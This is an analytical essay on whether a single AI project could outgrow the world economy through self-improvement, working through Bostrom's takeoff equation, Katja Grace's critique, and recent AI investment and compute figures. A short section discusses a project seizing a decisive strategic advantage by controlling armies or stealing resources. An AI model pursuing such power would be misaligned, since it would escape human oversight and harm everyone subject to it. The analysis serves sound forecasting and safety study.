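# Whether a single AI project could come to dominate world production through self-improvement

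## What would it mean for one AI project to dominate world production?

Writers on advanced artificial intelligence have long disagreed about how widely its gains would spread. Some expect them to reach the whole economy, as the gains from electricity did. Others think a single AI project could improve its own system until it outgrew the rest of the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for the second view in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his account, an AI near human level attracts interest and money, and the project behind it grows until it supplies most of the effort that improves its own system. The project then advances faster than everyone else.

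Katja Grace, a researcher who ran an online reading group on the book, was not persuaded by Bostrom's claim, though she did not call it false. In the group's discussion of the chapter, *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, she granted that effort would rise, but wrote that effort behind all sorts of projects rises all the time without any of them coming to rival the world as a source of its own useful inputs. She complained that the chapter gave no sense of how much the effort would grow, or of how much growth a project would need before it drove most of its own improvement.

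In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, which he called an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, warns against confusing Good's thesis with a general economic speedup. His example is a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which computers run emulations of scanned human brains and the world economy doubles in a matter of months. The economy in that model could grow this fast without one project dominating it. Bostrom's claim concerns local growth, meaning growth concentrated in one project.

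### Projects, inputs and loops

An AI project is one organisation, or one tightly coordinated group, that builds and improves an AI system. Yudkowsky similarly writes "agency" instead of "agent" to include well-coordinated groups. If five rival laboratories together produced most of the world's goods, no single project would dominate world production, even though AI as a whole would.

A project's inputs are the research labour, software, computing power, data, energy, and equipment it uses to improve its system, and the money that pays for them. It may make some of these itself and buy the rest. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts with software, where an AI might design better training algorithms or better ways of using computing power once the system is running. It then points out that other parts of AI development could also feed back on themselves. So a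 project could become self-sufficient in algorithms while still buying all its chips and electricity from outsiders. Its self-input share, the fraction of its inputs by value that its own output supplies, might then be quite low.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system improves AI systems, and the improved systems do the next round of work better. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term for loops whose gains soon fizzle out as well as for the explosions people often take it to mean. It also includes every degree of automation, from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. One of the paper's examples of partial automation is an AI that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, an operation that neural networks perform constantly. Recursive self-improvement in this broad sense has already begun, but that alone is very little evidence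 about whether one project will outgrow the world.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days.

### Bostrom's equation and his curve

Bostrom describes the speed of a takeoff with one relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

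Optimisation power is the amount of effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose a team applies 200 units of effort a year, and each point of improvement takes 20 units. The system gains 10 points a year. If the team doubles its effort, the gain rises to 20 points a year. But if the easy improvements have run out and each point now takes 40 units, the gain stays at 10.

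The equation is true by definition, because we calculate recalcitrance by dividing effort by progress and have no separate way to measure it. It is still useful for sorting the arguments, since anyone who predicts explosive progress must hold, as Bostrom does, that effort will rise, recalcitrance will fall, or both.

Intelligence also has no agreed scale. One participant in the reading group suggested measuring productivity instead, in terms of economically useful products. Another objected that market value is a poor measure of intellect, citing the earnings of professional athletes. Productivity is still an attractive measure for a claim about production, which concerns the value of goods and services. But the equation does not specify how gains in intelligence translate into output. A system that became twice as good at mathematics might add twice as much to output, a hundred times as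 much, or hardly anything.

Bostrom also drew a curve of capability against time, with four milestones on it:

1. *Human level.* The system matches a representative adult who has the information sources and technical aids of a developed country.
2. *Crossover.* Beyond this point the system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions and no longer from the work of others. In terms of the equation, the system itself now supplies more than half of the optimisation power.
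3. *The capacity of civilisation.* One system is as capable as all of humanity together.
4. *Strong superintelligence.* The system is far beyond that.

The curve is an illustration, not a forecast, and even the order of its milestones is uncertain. Bostrom fixed the human and civilisational lines at their 2014 levels, but a commenter in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics* points out that people and institutions may keep improving while the AI does. Outsiders would then contribute more to improving the AI, and it would have to be more capable before its own contribution exceeded theirs. Crossover would move up the chart while the line for strong superintelligence stayed fixed, so an AI could in principle reach strong superintelligence before crossover. Another participant wanted all the lines to slope upwards, since the aids available to an ordinary adult keep improving.

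### Three claims that are easy to run together

Talk of a project "taking off" can mean at least three things:

- (a) The project drives most of its own improvement.
- (b) The project innovates faster than everyone else together.
- (c) The project produces most of the world's output.

Only (c) is literally about dominating world production. A simple case shows that (c) does not automatically follow from (a), although the curve can make it seem to, because it rises through crossover and continues past the capacity of civilisation.

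Suppose a family workshop on a remote island makes its own tools and charcoal, grows its own food and buys nothing. Every improvement in its tools comes from someone in the workshop finding a better way to make them, so its self-input share is 100% and it has been past crossover since it opened. But four people working in the evenings find very few improvements compared with the millions of engineers elsewhere, and their output is too small to show up in any world total. The workshop therefore meets (a) but falls far short of (b) and (c). An AI laboratory that cut itself off with a fixed stock of computers and let its system rewrite its own code could end up in the same position.

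The implication also fails in the other direction. According to a separate comment in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, even the fastest growth does not imply crossover, because a massive project might still trade mostly with the rest of society, rely largely on other people's innovations and contribute its own to wider progress. Such a project could conceivably be large enough for (c) without ever satisfying (a).

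Out-innovating the world would not necessarily mean dominating its production, because much of world output consists of housing, food, transport, medical care and the like. A project could make more discoveries in a year than all other researchers combined and still produce few of these things, particularly if it sold its discoveries to the firms that produce them. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, thinks a successful project will probably find it obvious whether to sell or hoard once it sees its situation, even though observers cannot tell in advance which option that will be. Her example is a lone inventor of writing, who might reasonably have seen it as a way to speed up self-improvement radically but probably still should not have hoarded it to grab power alone.

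If a project sells its AI program, the question arises of whose output counts. Grace describes a program whose copies contribute more than the rest of humanity combined, but are controlled by many different parties. She regards this as the usual outcome for a new technology. The project that wrote the program may collect only a licence fee, even though the copies produce most of the output. For (c) to be a claim about one project, it must count only the output that the project owns or directs.

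### Producing most of the world's goods and ruling the world

Bostrom's own concern in the following chapter is what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other assets large enough for complete world domination. This may well be easier to achieve than producing most of the world's output, though it sounds harder. A commenter on Grace's post, diegocaleiro, argued that a project would not need half of the world economy if it controlled a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. He added that a project able to steal faster than the world economy grows would not need to produce anything.

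Joshua Fox offered the example of the Spanish conquests in America, where a few hundred men twice brought down large empires. Other readers replied that disease and hostage-taking were major causes, and that local rebels joined the Spaniards in large numbers. Those replies weaken the conquests as evidence for the power of superior technology, but the conquerors still plainly did not out-produce the empires they conquered.

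Economic size does not guarantee control either. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a guest section to Grace's post, thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets seized by force than to start stealing the world's resources and get away with it. Claims about whether an AI could seize power and claims about how much its project could produce therefore need separate evidence.

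### How far a billion-dollar project would have to go

According to the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), the world produced goods and services worth about 118.2 trillion dollars in 2025 at market exchange rates. The projection for 2026 is 126.3 trillion. (At purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries, the 2026 figure is 222.8 trillion.) A project budget of 1 billion dollars is about one part in 126,000 of the 2026 total at market exchange rates.

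In 2014 Christiano wrote that, for Bostrom's scenario to occur, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He considered this conceivable but unlikely. When diegocaleiro objected that the requirement was too strong, Christiano answered that even a 10,000-fold increase would leave the team with a modest fraction of total output, and that after a 1,000-fold increase it would still be smaller than the world's militaries.

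The current figures support him. If output rises in step with productivity, a 10,000-fold increase turns 1 billion dollars into 10 trillion, about 8% of world output in 2026. A 1,000-fold increase yields 1 trillion, or less than 1%. To match everyone else's present output, the project would need a roughly 126,000-fold increase, nearly thirteen times Christiano's figure. Christiano's number makes more sense as an estimate for claim (b). He had just argued that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world unless its advantage outweighs its smaller size, and the world's research is much smaller than its total production.

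All of this is rough, because a budget measures what a project spends, not what it makes, and a project that sold 10,000 times as much of one product would soon drive the price down. Prices could also move in its favour. Christiano imagined AI research capacity abruptly going from a small part of the world's wealth to most of it, so that a company with 0.01% of the world's resources would suddenly have 90%. He thought this not too likely either, but a project's share of world output does depend on what people will pay as well as on how much it produces.

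A project that starts with 100 billion dollars would need to grow only about 1,260-fold to match the rest of the world's present output. One that starts with 1 billion dollars would need about 17 doublings. If it doubled its output every year while the rest of the world grew at the 2.6% that the IMF projects for 2026, it would catch up after 17 to 18 years. To catch up in a fast takeoff of two days, it would have to double its output about every three hours.

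## What is the argument that a project could grow to that point?

Bostrom makes his case in the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence*. He concedes that such a fast transition has no historical precedent. The nearest parallels, the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, took decades at least and more often centuries. He still concludes that a takeoff, if one happens, will probably be explosive, because people will put more effort into the leading system at about the time when it becomes easier to improve, or at least no harder.

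### From human effort to the system's own

The argument begins with a system that has reached the level of an ordinary human adult. People still do most of the work of improving it. Some work for the project, and others are outsiders whose results it can use, such as university computer scientists and chip makers. Bostrom expects both groups to do more once the approach looks promising, with researchers working harder and the project hiring more of them and buying more computing power. If human-level AI comes as a surprise, a small project might suddenly attract intense effort from around the world, though he notes that some of that effort could go to its competitors.

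Meanwhile recalcitrance stays level or falls, though Bostrom does not treat this as a law. People usually make the easiest improvements first, so later ones are harder, but he compares some problems to a jigsaw puzzle, in which the edges go quickly, the middle is slow, and the last pieces are easy again because few gaps remain. He thinks recalcitrance is high for most ways of making people or organisations cleverer. For example, a vast amount of work goes into improving organisations, yet humanity's total capacity grows by perhaps a couple of per cent a year. A machine that has just reached human level may be easier to improve, because its owners can rewrite its code, give it more to read or run it on more computers.

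At some point, called the crossover, the system may supply most of the effort to improve itself. Each gain in its capability then adds to the effort that goes into the next one. Bostrom thinks the system might in some scenarios double its capability in seconds if the improvement happens at electronic speeds, for instance through better algorithms. Growth that requires new computers and factories would take longer.

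All of this concerns how fast one system improves. Bostrom lists the question of what fraction of the world economy will take part in the takeoff as related but distinct, in the caption to his curve.

### The equations in Bostrom's box

Bostrom puts the mathematics in a separate box. He starts by splitting the effort, O, into three parts:

O = O(system) + O(project) + O(world)

The last term covers only outside effort to improve this particular system. A project can therefore exceed it with far less talent than the rest of the world has, because most of that talent is working on other things. For a completely isolated project, the term is roughly zero. Bostrom adds in a note that even an isolated project would have started with computers, ideas and trained people that the world economy took centuries to produce. At crossover, O(system) overtakes the sum of the other two terms.

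What happens next depends on recalcitrance. If effort and recalcitrance are both constant, capability rises in a straight line. Now suppose that recalcitrance is a constant k, and that the system does all the work, with an effort equal to its intelligence I. Then

dI/dt = I/k, which gives I = A·e^(t/k)

where A is the starting level. This is exponential growth, with a doubling time of about 0.69k.

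In Bostrom's more dramatic example, recalcitrance falls. He supposes that people apply a constant effort c and that the system's capability doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of improvement in chips and software combined. Constant effort can keep producing doublings only if each unit of effort achieves more as the system improves, so he sets recalcitrance at 1/I, and the equation becomes dI/dt = cI. Then he adds the system's own effort:

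dI/dt = (c + I) × I

At crossover the system's contribution, I, equals the human contribution, c, so the total effort is twice what people supply. Capability then doubles in 7.5 months instead of 18, again in 4.7 months, and again in 2.7. The solution goes to infinity 18 months after crossover. Bostrom says that the system grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, but the equation gives 17.97. At 17.9 months the system has grown only about 260-fold. The two dates are about two days apart, but growth is so fast by then that capability almost quadruples between them.

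Most of this speed comes from the assumption about recalcitrance. The table compares Bostrom's example with two variants of the same equation. All three start at the same crossover with the same initial speed, and human effort stays constant in each.

| Recalcitrance after crossover | Shape of growth | First doubling | Thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion to capability (Bostrom's example) | Infinite at a finite date | 7.5 months | 18 months |
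| Stays constant | Exponential | 10.5 months | 13.5 years |
| Rises in proportion to capability | Nearly linear | 15.4 months | About 2,150 years |

The system has reached crossover in every row, so crossover by itself implies very little about speed. An observer would also struggle to tell the cases apart early on, since the first doublings differ by only a factor of two. Bostrom's general claim is more modest than his example. He says the feedback tends strongly to make the takeoff faster than it would otherwise have been, which is true even in the last row.

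*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* covers the same kinds of growth with one formula, in which capability A grows at a rate of kA^r. Growth is linear when r is 0, exponential when r is 1, and reaches infinity at a finite date when r is above 1. But the paper argues that smooth equations make reaching infinity look easier than it is. AI development goes in rounds, such as designing and training a successor, and no finite number of rounds can add up to infinity, however large each gain is. To reach infinity by a finite date, the rounds would have to shrink quickly towards zero length. In Bostrom's example, the tenth doubling after crossover takes about 18 hours. A project that needed a month to train each new version would fall behind his curve after the first few doublings, although it could still grow faster than exponentially. Bostrom expects growth to stop following the curve once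 the system approaches physical limits, if not sooner.

It is also unclear what I and O measure. Bostrom calls his relation merely qualitative until someone specifies how to quantify intelligence, effort and recalcitrance. *What is optimization power, formally?* argues that the book's definition of optimisation power is empty because it uses only the other quantities in the equation. That is a little harsh, because Bostrom does describe optimisation power as quality-weighted effort, but he gives no unit for it.

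*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) makes a stronger version of this objection. If intelligence means the whole range of human mental abilities, there is no single variable to put into the equation, and a system might have to improve many separate skills in the right balance before it became better at designing AI. If intelligence is instead one number, like IQ, a system could score highly and still be useless at designing AI. A reader replied that an AI could improve itself along several variables at once. That seems right, since several quantities can feed back on one another just as one can feed back on itself, but the skill that improves most slowly could then hold back the rest.

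Even if people agreed on how to rank systems, the shape of the growth would depend on the scale used to measure it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the usual rating system. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. A change of scale can therefore turn constant recalcitrance into falling recalcitrance, even though the technology is the same.

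### Grace's ten steps

In October 2014 Grace set out the chapter's argument for her reading group as a chain of ten steps. She included the assumptions that it seemed to use without stating them, labelled "added" here:

1. Growth in intelligence equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. (True by definition.)
2. Once AI reaches human level, the recalcitrance of AI research will probably fall or hold steady.
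3. After that point, more optimisation power will go into AI research.
4. *Added:* The ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance will stay about as high for a while before crossover.
5. *Added:* Either a high ratio before crossover will make growth explosive, or crossover is close.
6. Human-level AI will therefore reach crossover within minutes to years. (From 1 to 5.)
7. After crossover, optimisation power will climb ever faster, in line with the AI's own capacity.
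8. *Added:* Recalcitrance will not rise much between crossover and superintelligence.
9. An AI at crossover will therefore reach superintelligence within minutes to years. (From 7 and 8.)
10. Human-level AI will therefore probably become superintelligent within minutes to years. (From 6 and 9.)

She asked readers to tell her if she had failed to do the argument justice.

The table above shows how much depends on step 8, the assumption that recalcitrance will not rise much after crossover. One participant in the group challenged this assumption using complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. Many practical problems, such as finding the best possible schedule for a large set of tasks, probably take exponential time to solve exactly. If each extra task doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more tasks. The same participant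 admitted that general-purpose programs for such problems had done well in practice over the previous decade, which weakens the objection. An AI may only need schedules that are better than its rivals', even if they are imperfect. Another participant objected that some physical experiments take a fixed time however clever the experimenter is.

Grace thought step 5 the most controversial. It has to get from "effort is high" to "crossover comes soon", and nobody has said how high effort must be. Bostrom's own equation shows how much the time to crossover depends on the AI's initial contribution. Suppose that people's effort stays constant and recalcitrance falls as in his example. If a human-level AI contributes 1% as much effort to its own improvement as people do, crossover is 8.5 years away. If it starts at 0.01%, crossover takes more than 18 years, and if it starts at 50%, only 10.5 months.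 So one way for step 5 to be true is for the AI to be doing a good share of the work already when it reaches human level, so that crossover lies close to that level.

Growth could instead become explosive while people are still doing most of the work. Suppose the AI again starts at 1%, but people multiply their effort by ten as soon as it reaches human level. Crossover then requires ten times as much capability, because the AI has more human effort to overtake. But it arrives after 16 months instead of 8.5 years, because the extra effort improves the AI so much faster. Interest and investment can therefore produce the explosive growth Bostrom's argument needs, if they are large enough and recalcitrance falls.

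If recalcitrance holds steady, which step 2 allows, crossover would instead take about 148 years on this scale, assuming constant human effort and a 1% start. These starting shares are invented, and Bostrom gives none. The problem with step 5 is that the results range from months to more than a century, and the chapter contains no figures that would narrow that range.

According to Grace, the long debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky was mostly about the two halves of this step, and Hanson returned to it when he reviewed Bostrom's book. She also mentions the writer Kevin Kelly, who doubts that faster thinking would speed up progress much, because slower processes would soon limit the pace.

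### Would the easy gains still be there at human level?

The chapter gives more support for step 2, on recalcitrance, than for the steps Grace added. Bostrom names several easy gains that could be available to a system when it reaches human level. He calls a reserve of such gains an overhang.

One way an AI could improve quickly is by reading. Bostrom imagines a descendant of TextRunner, a University of Washington program that extracted information from 500 million web pages. The descendant understands text as well as a ten-year-old child but reads at a machine's speed. It thinks faster than an adult but knows much less, so on balance it might be about as capable as a person. Within a few weeks it masters everything in the Library of Congress and becomes at least weakly superintelligent.

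Grace asked why anyone would have an AI that could read so fast but had not yet read most of the internet. It would surely have done that reading earlier, while it was a worse AI and still learning to read. By the time it matched a person, its performance would already include whatever it had gained from the reading.

Bostrom points out that twice the money buys roughly twice the computers, at least in the short term, and that a program that runs on one PC could run on thousands for only a million dollars. Custom chips might add another factor of ten to a hundred. Grace makes the same reply about spare hardware as she did before. If hardware is cheap and useful, and can partly substitute for good software, she would be surprised to find a project that was not already using a lot of it. Bostrom partly concedes this, allowing that the first human-level system may come from a large project with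 expensive supercomputers, which nobody could scale up cheaply.

One participant in the reading group took the opposite view, estimating that a well-funded team might gain a factor of 1,000 by buying hardware and another 1,000 by making its code more efficient, for a millionfold gain within about two years. Grace asked why the team would have left its code so inefficient until then. The participant answered that developers usually get a program working first and tune it afterwards. That is true of much software, but a project struggling to reach human level would have had good reason to tune its code along the way. Grace also noted that a thousandfold efficiency gain might leave no hardware to spare, because it might only make a previously unaffordable program barely affordable.

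Another possibility is that human-level AI requires just one more idea, which programmers keep missing. Bostrom writes that the system might then leap from below human level to far above it when somebody finally has the idea. Grace thought this conceivable but rare on a large scale. She added that the argument isn't specific to intelligence, since one could say the same of any project that has not yet succeeded.

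The best answer to Grace is that some abilities may have a threshold. Another participant suggested that an AI below human level might be unable to read at all, or that the right algorithm might be so different from earlier methods that it does nothing until it suddenly works. The library and the spare computers would then go unused because no existing system could benefit from them, however hard its developers tried.

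Bostrom describes one way this could happen. An AI might have a set of specialised problem-solving techniques and weaker general reasoning, and always act on the better of the two answers. Its developers could improve the general reasoning for years without seeing any change in performance, because the specialised techniques would still give better answers. Once the general reasoning overtook them, the whole system would improve at the faster rate. Grace read this as a case of mistaking low recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement, for high, since the general reasoning was improving quickly all along. She is right about the general reasoning, but the abilities of the whole system would still jump.

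The participant who proposed the threshold also saw its weakness, which is that someone still has to explain why the ability would arrive abruptly. The unused resources can't be the reason, because they would be unused only if the ability arrived abruptly. Grace's reply therefore puts the burden of proof on Bostrom but doesn't settle the matter.

A different defence of Bostrom was that the timing does not matter. A machine already has enormous speed and memory, so once the quality of its reasoning reaches human level, it will be superhuman overall. This may well be correct, but it only means that the machine would start from a higher level. It would have no unread texts left to help it grow further.

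Experience with large language models has since settled much of the dispute about reading in Grace's favour. Developers trained the models on much of the public internet while the models were still far below human level at most intellectual work, and that training is how they became capable. Bostrom imagined a machine that reads fast but knows little because it has not yet read the internet. The first human-level AI now looks unlikely to be like that.

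The models also count against the idea that a small project could grow by adding cheap hardware, because their developers train them on very large collections of specialised chips. A thousandfold expansion would be cheap only for a project that started on something like a PC. If a project already spends 10 billion dollars a year on computing, multiplying that by 1,000 at constant prices would take 10 trillion dollars a year, about 8% of world output in 2026.

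Developers do end up with one kind of spare hardware, because training a large model takes far more computation than getting one answer from it. When training ends, the same machines can run a great many copies of the finished model at once. This was also true of earlier models, so the first human-level system would not be unique in this respect. But copies add much more to a project once they can complete a piece of research by themselves. If models gain that ability within one or two generations, the project acquires a large research staff on computers it already owns. The threshold argument is much more plausible here than in the case of the unread library, though that staff may still be small compared with the rest of the world's.

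### More effort, but how much more?

Grace added that even where easy gains exist, a project can use each of them only once. Hardware in general may keep getting better, but that helps every software project, not AI in particular. She concluded that the argument for fast growth has to rest on a huge increase in optimisation power, and she thought Bostrom intended it that way.

Grace's main objection is that more effort is a long way from the amount the project would need to reach crossover, the point where it supplies as much of its own useful input as the world does. The chapter doesn't say how much effort would grow or how far away crossover is. For a project to take over the world, either effort would have to grow far more than it does when other technologies become popular, or crossover would have to be unusually near. Grace found the arguments too qualitative to show that anything unusual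 would happen, or to distinguish AI from other technologies.

Bostrom has a partial answer to the complaint about other technologies. A more capable AI can do more of the design work that improves it, whereas a better solar panel does not design solar panels. This is a good reason to expect feedback from AI that most technologies lack, but it does not establish how strong that feedback will be. The worked examples above range from months to centuries, depending on numbers that Bostrom does not provide.

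He could also say that Grace sets the bar too high, since a system at crossover has to outdo only the effort that others put into that one system. Grace's higher bar is still the right one for a project that is to outgrow the world, because such a project has to replace the chips, discoveries and trained people that everyone else goes on producing, or do without them. A project that cut itself off from them could reach crossover while staying as small as the island workshop, and it might then improve more slowly than its rivals.

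Grace's verdict was only that the chapter's case is insufficient. Whether its conclusion is false she left to a longer discussion.

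## How far do interest and money raise the effort behind one project?

The first stage of Bostrom's argument depends on people's interest in a promising system, which brings it money and staff. The investment boom after ChatGPT's release in 2022 now provides some of the numbers that Grace found missing from his chapter.

### From interest to money

The largest spenders are Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. All four build data centres for their own use, and all but Meta also have large businesses renting computers to others. Their capital spending, on buildings, chips and other equipment, came to about 250 billion dollars in 2024 and more than 400 billion in 2025. After the first quarter of 2026 they planned to spend about 725 billion that year. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their plans for the year, as of October, at 720 to 740 billion, and their third-quarter spending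 at over 210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

These sums equal about 0.3% of world output in 2025 and 0.6% in 2026. They include some spending that has little to do with AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses, and leave out the AI equipment that other companies buy. The research group Epoch AI tries to count all capital spending on AI. According to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), this spending will approach a rate of 1 trillion dollars a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output.

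Customers are also paying more. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former researchers at OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), sells access to its Claude AI models. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33 billion, citing the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $13.07 billion, based on press reports of an audited statement.

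Newspapers often quote a run rate instead, which scales up recent sales to a full year and needs to be read with care. OpenAI's run rate was about 50 billion dollars in September 2026, but investors believed it had reached 70 billion. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* explains that they had taken an August estimate of 40 billion and added the 70% growth that OpenAI later told them about. The run rate was still about 50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Anthropic had reported a run rate of 65 billion at the end of July.

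If Anthropic's fourth quarter matches its third, its revenue for 2026 will be about 50 billion dollars, or 0.04% of world output. Even this overstates its contribution, because a company adds to world output only its sales minus what it buys from other firms. In the first half of the year, Anthropic's revenue was 16.3 billion dollars, and it spent 8.95 billion on computing, nearly all of it on other companies' equipment. That leaves about 7.3 billion before subtracting its other purchases. Adding up revenues across the industry would count the same dollars several times, since Anthropic's computing bill is also revenue for Amazon and Google.

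### How much of the money becomes effort?

Bostrom's equation includes the effort that goes into improving the system. A company's revenue is a poor guide to that effort, because a good part of any AI company's computing power goes to answering customers' questions. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that in 2025 OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between serving users and research, including training new models. OpenAI has committed about 50 billion dollars to computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and around half of that may go to improving its models.

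*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) estimates that Anthropic spent at least 5.9 billion dollars on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, up from 1.2 billion a year earlier. This measure of effort grew fivefold while revenue grew fourteenfold.

Headcount grew more slowly still. Mint reports that Anthropic's revenue per employee over twelve months rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million. Together with the revenue figures, this implies a staff of very roughly 5,000, up from about 2,000 the year before. Bostrom weights effort by quality, so a few exceptional researchers could matter more than the headcount suggests, but nobody has a measure of that.

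Anthropic has also raised money faster than it could use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised 141 billion dollars and still had 131 billion on hand. He reads the prospectus as a plan for recursive self-improvement, so investors are now funding nearly the same loop that Bostrom described. In November the company raised another 107 billion dollars in what WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) calls the biggest public offering in history. Yet Anthropic told investors that its customers wanted more computing power than it had.

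A company can't turn money into computing power immediately, because chips and data centres take time to build. When several rich companies bid for the same limited supply, some of their money only raises the price. Epoch AI estimates that the price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause.

Fivefold growth in a year is still extraordinary. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). Grace doubted that AI would attract much more effort than other technologies do when they become popular, but on this point Bostrom's expectation has held up well, at least for the leading companies.

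### One project or the whole field?

A project that grows tenfold while its field also grows tenfold keeps the same share of the field's effort. It may get much better, and may even approach crossover, but it does not gain on its rivals. Bostrom allowed that some of the new effort could go to competitors, and a great deal of it has.

The best measure of the effort behind a project is its share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Its estimates for five leading laboratories imply the shares below.

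| Laboratory | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The world total is uncertain too. If chips take six months to install instead of three, only about 12 million were running, and each laboratory's share was a third higher. Either way, the median estimates put every laboratory below a fifth of the total. OpenAI may not have had the largest share, because its estimated range overlaps with DeepMind's.

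OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years. In 2025 it roughly quadrupled while the world's total tripled, so OpenAI's share rose by only about a third that year. Several years of such growth could still concentrate computing power heavily. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power and keep quadrupling theirs each year while the total triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five, after which they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. The illustration assumes that neither they nor the industry slows down, and the 80% would be split between two rival companies.

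The lead in revenue can change quickly. In 2025 Anthropic's revenue was about a third of OpenAI's. In the third quarter of 2026 it was about 17 billion dollars, against 10 billion for OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, which relies on an unnamed source for OpenAI's figure. Both companies grew by nearly half from the previous quarter, so neither gained on the other. The comparison is rough because the companies count sales through cloud partners differently. Anthropic counts the full price of the models its partners sell, while OpenAI counted only 20% before 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

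The rivals also invest in and supply one another. Google, which has its own AI laboratory, DeepMind, has committed up to 40 billion dollars to Anthropic. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, rents an entire data centre to Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A surge of interest in Anthropic therefore enriches several of its competitors.

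Outside investors have spread their money in the same way. SpaceX raised 75 billion dollars when it listed its shares in June 2026, five months before Anthropic's sale, and OpenAI was completing a funding round that valued it at 1.25 trillion dollars. Investors who expect AI to be valuable but don't know which company will win have good reason to back several. A government, by contrast, can put its money into a single effort, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project and Apollo.

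### Does more effort bring faster progress?

Grace looked for evidence on this in renewable energy, which she picked before she knew what the data would show. Funding in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose steeply around 1980, as the United States under President Carter responded to the oil crisis of 1979. She found surprisingly little relation between this funding and technical progress in renewables, and some of the progress curves were almost straight.

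This is one technology, and Grace only compared the charts by eye. Research may take decades to affect the price of a solar panel, which would blur any link between the two curves. Perhaps progress would have slowed without the extra money, in which case the money did a lot of good that the charts don't show. The case is a reason not to assume that a jump in funding produces a jump in progress, but it shows little else.

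Computer chips provide better evidence. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues found that progress has continued at about this rate, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Whether recalcitrance rose depends on how we measure progress. It rose 18-fold if we count doublings of the number of transistors on a chip. But over forty years of doubling every two years, that number rises about a millionfold, so the latest doubling adds about a million times as many transistors as the first. If we count transistors instead of doublings, the research became more than 50,000 times more productive.

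On either scale, the result undermines part of Bostrom's worked example, in which constant human effort sustains the historical pace of improvement in chips and software. Chipmakers needed increasing effort to sustain their part of that pace. If we measure progress in transistors, recalcitrance fell as chips improved, but more slowly than in his example. Growth could still accelerate once a system does its own research, depending on the returns to that research, but a project that relies on people needs more and more of them to maintain the same doubling time.

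AI research has followed a similar pattern, with much faster growth on both sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Improvements after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools or to reason at greater length, may add another factor of three a year, according to an informal estimate by Anthropic. Altogether, models improve as if training computation were growing more than 30-fold a year.

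These figures give a rough idea of what money buys. A project that suddenly got ten times as much computing power for training would have what it would otherwise reach in about 18 months, at the usual growth of 4.5-fold a year. Because total improvement is faster, at 30-fold a year, the extra computation is worth only about eight months of progress. A project could do a lot with an eight-month lead, but its rivals would also be growing, and it would need another tenfold increase to gain the next eight months.

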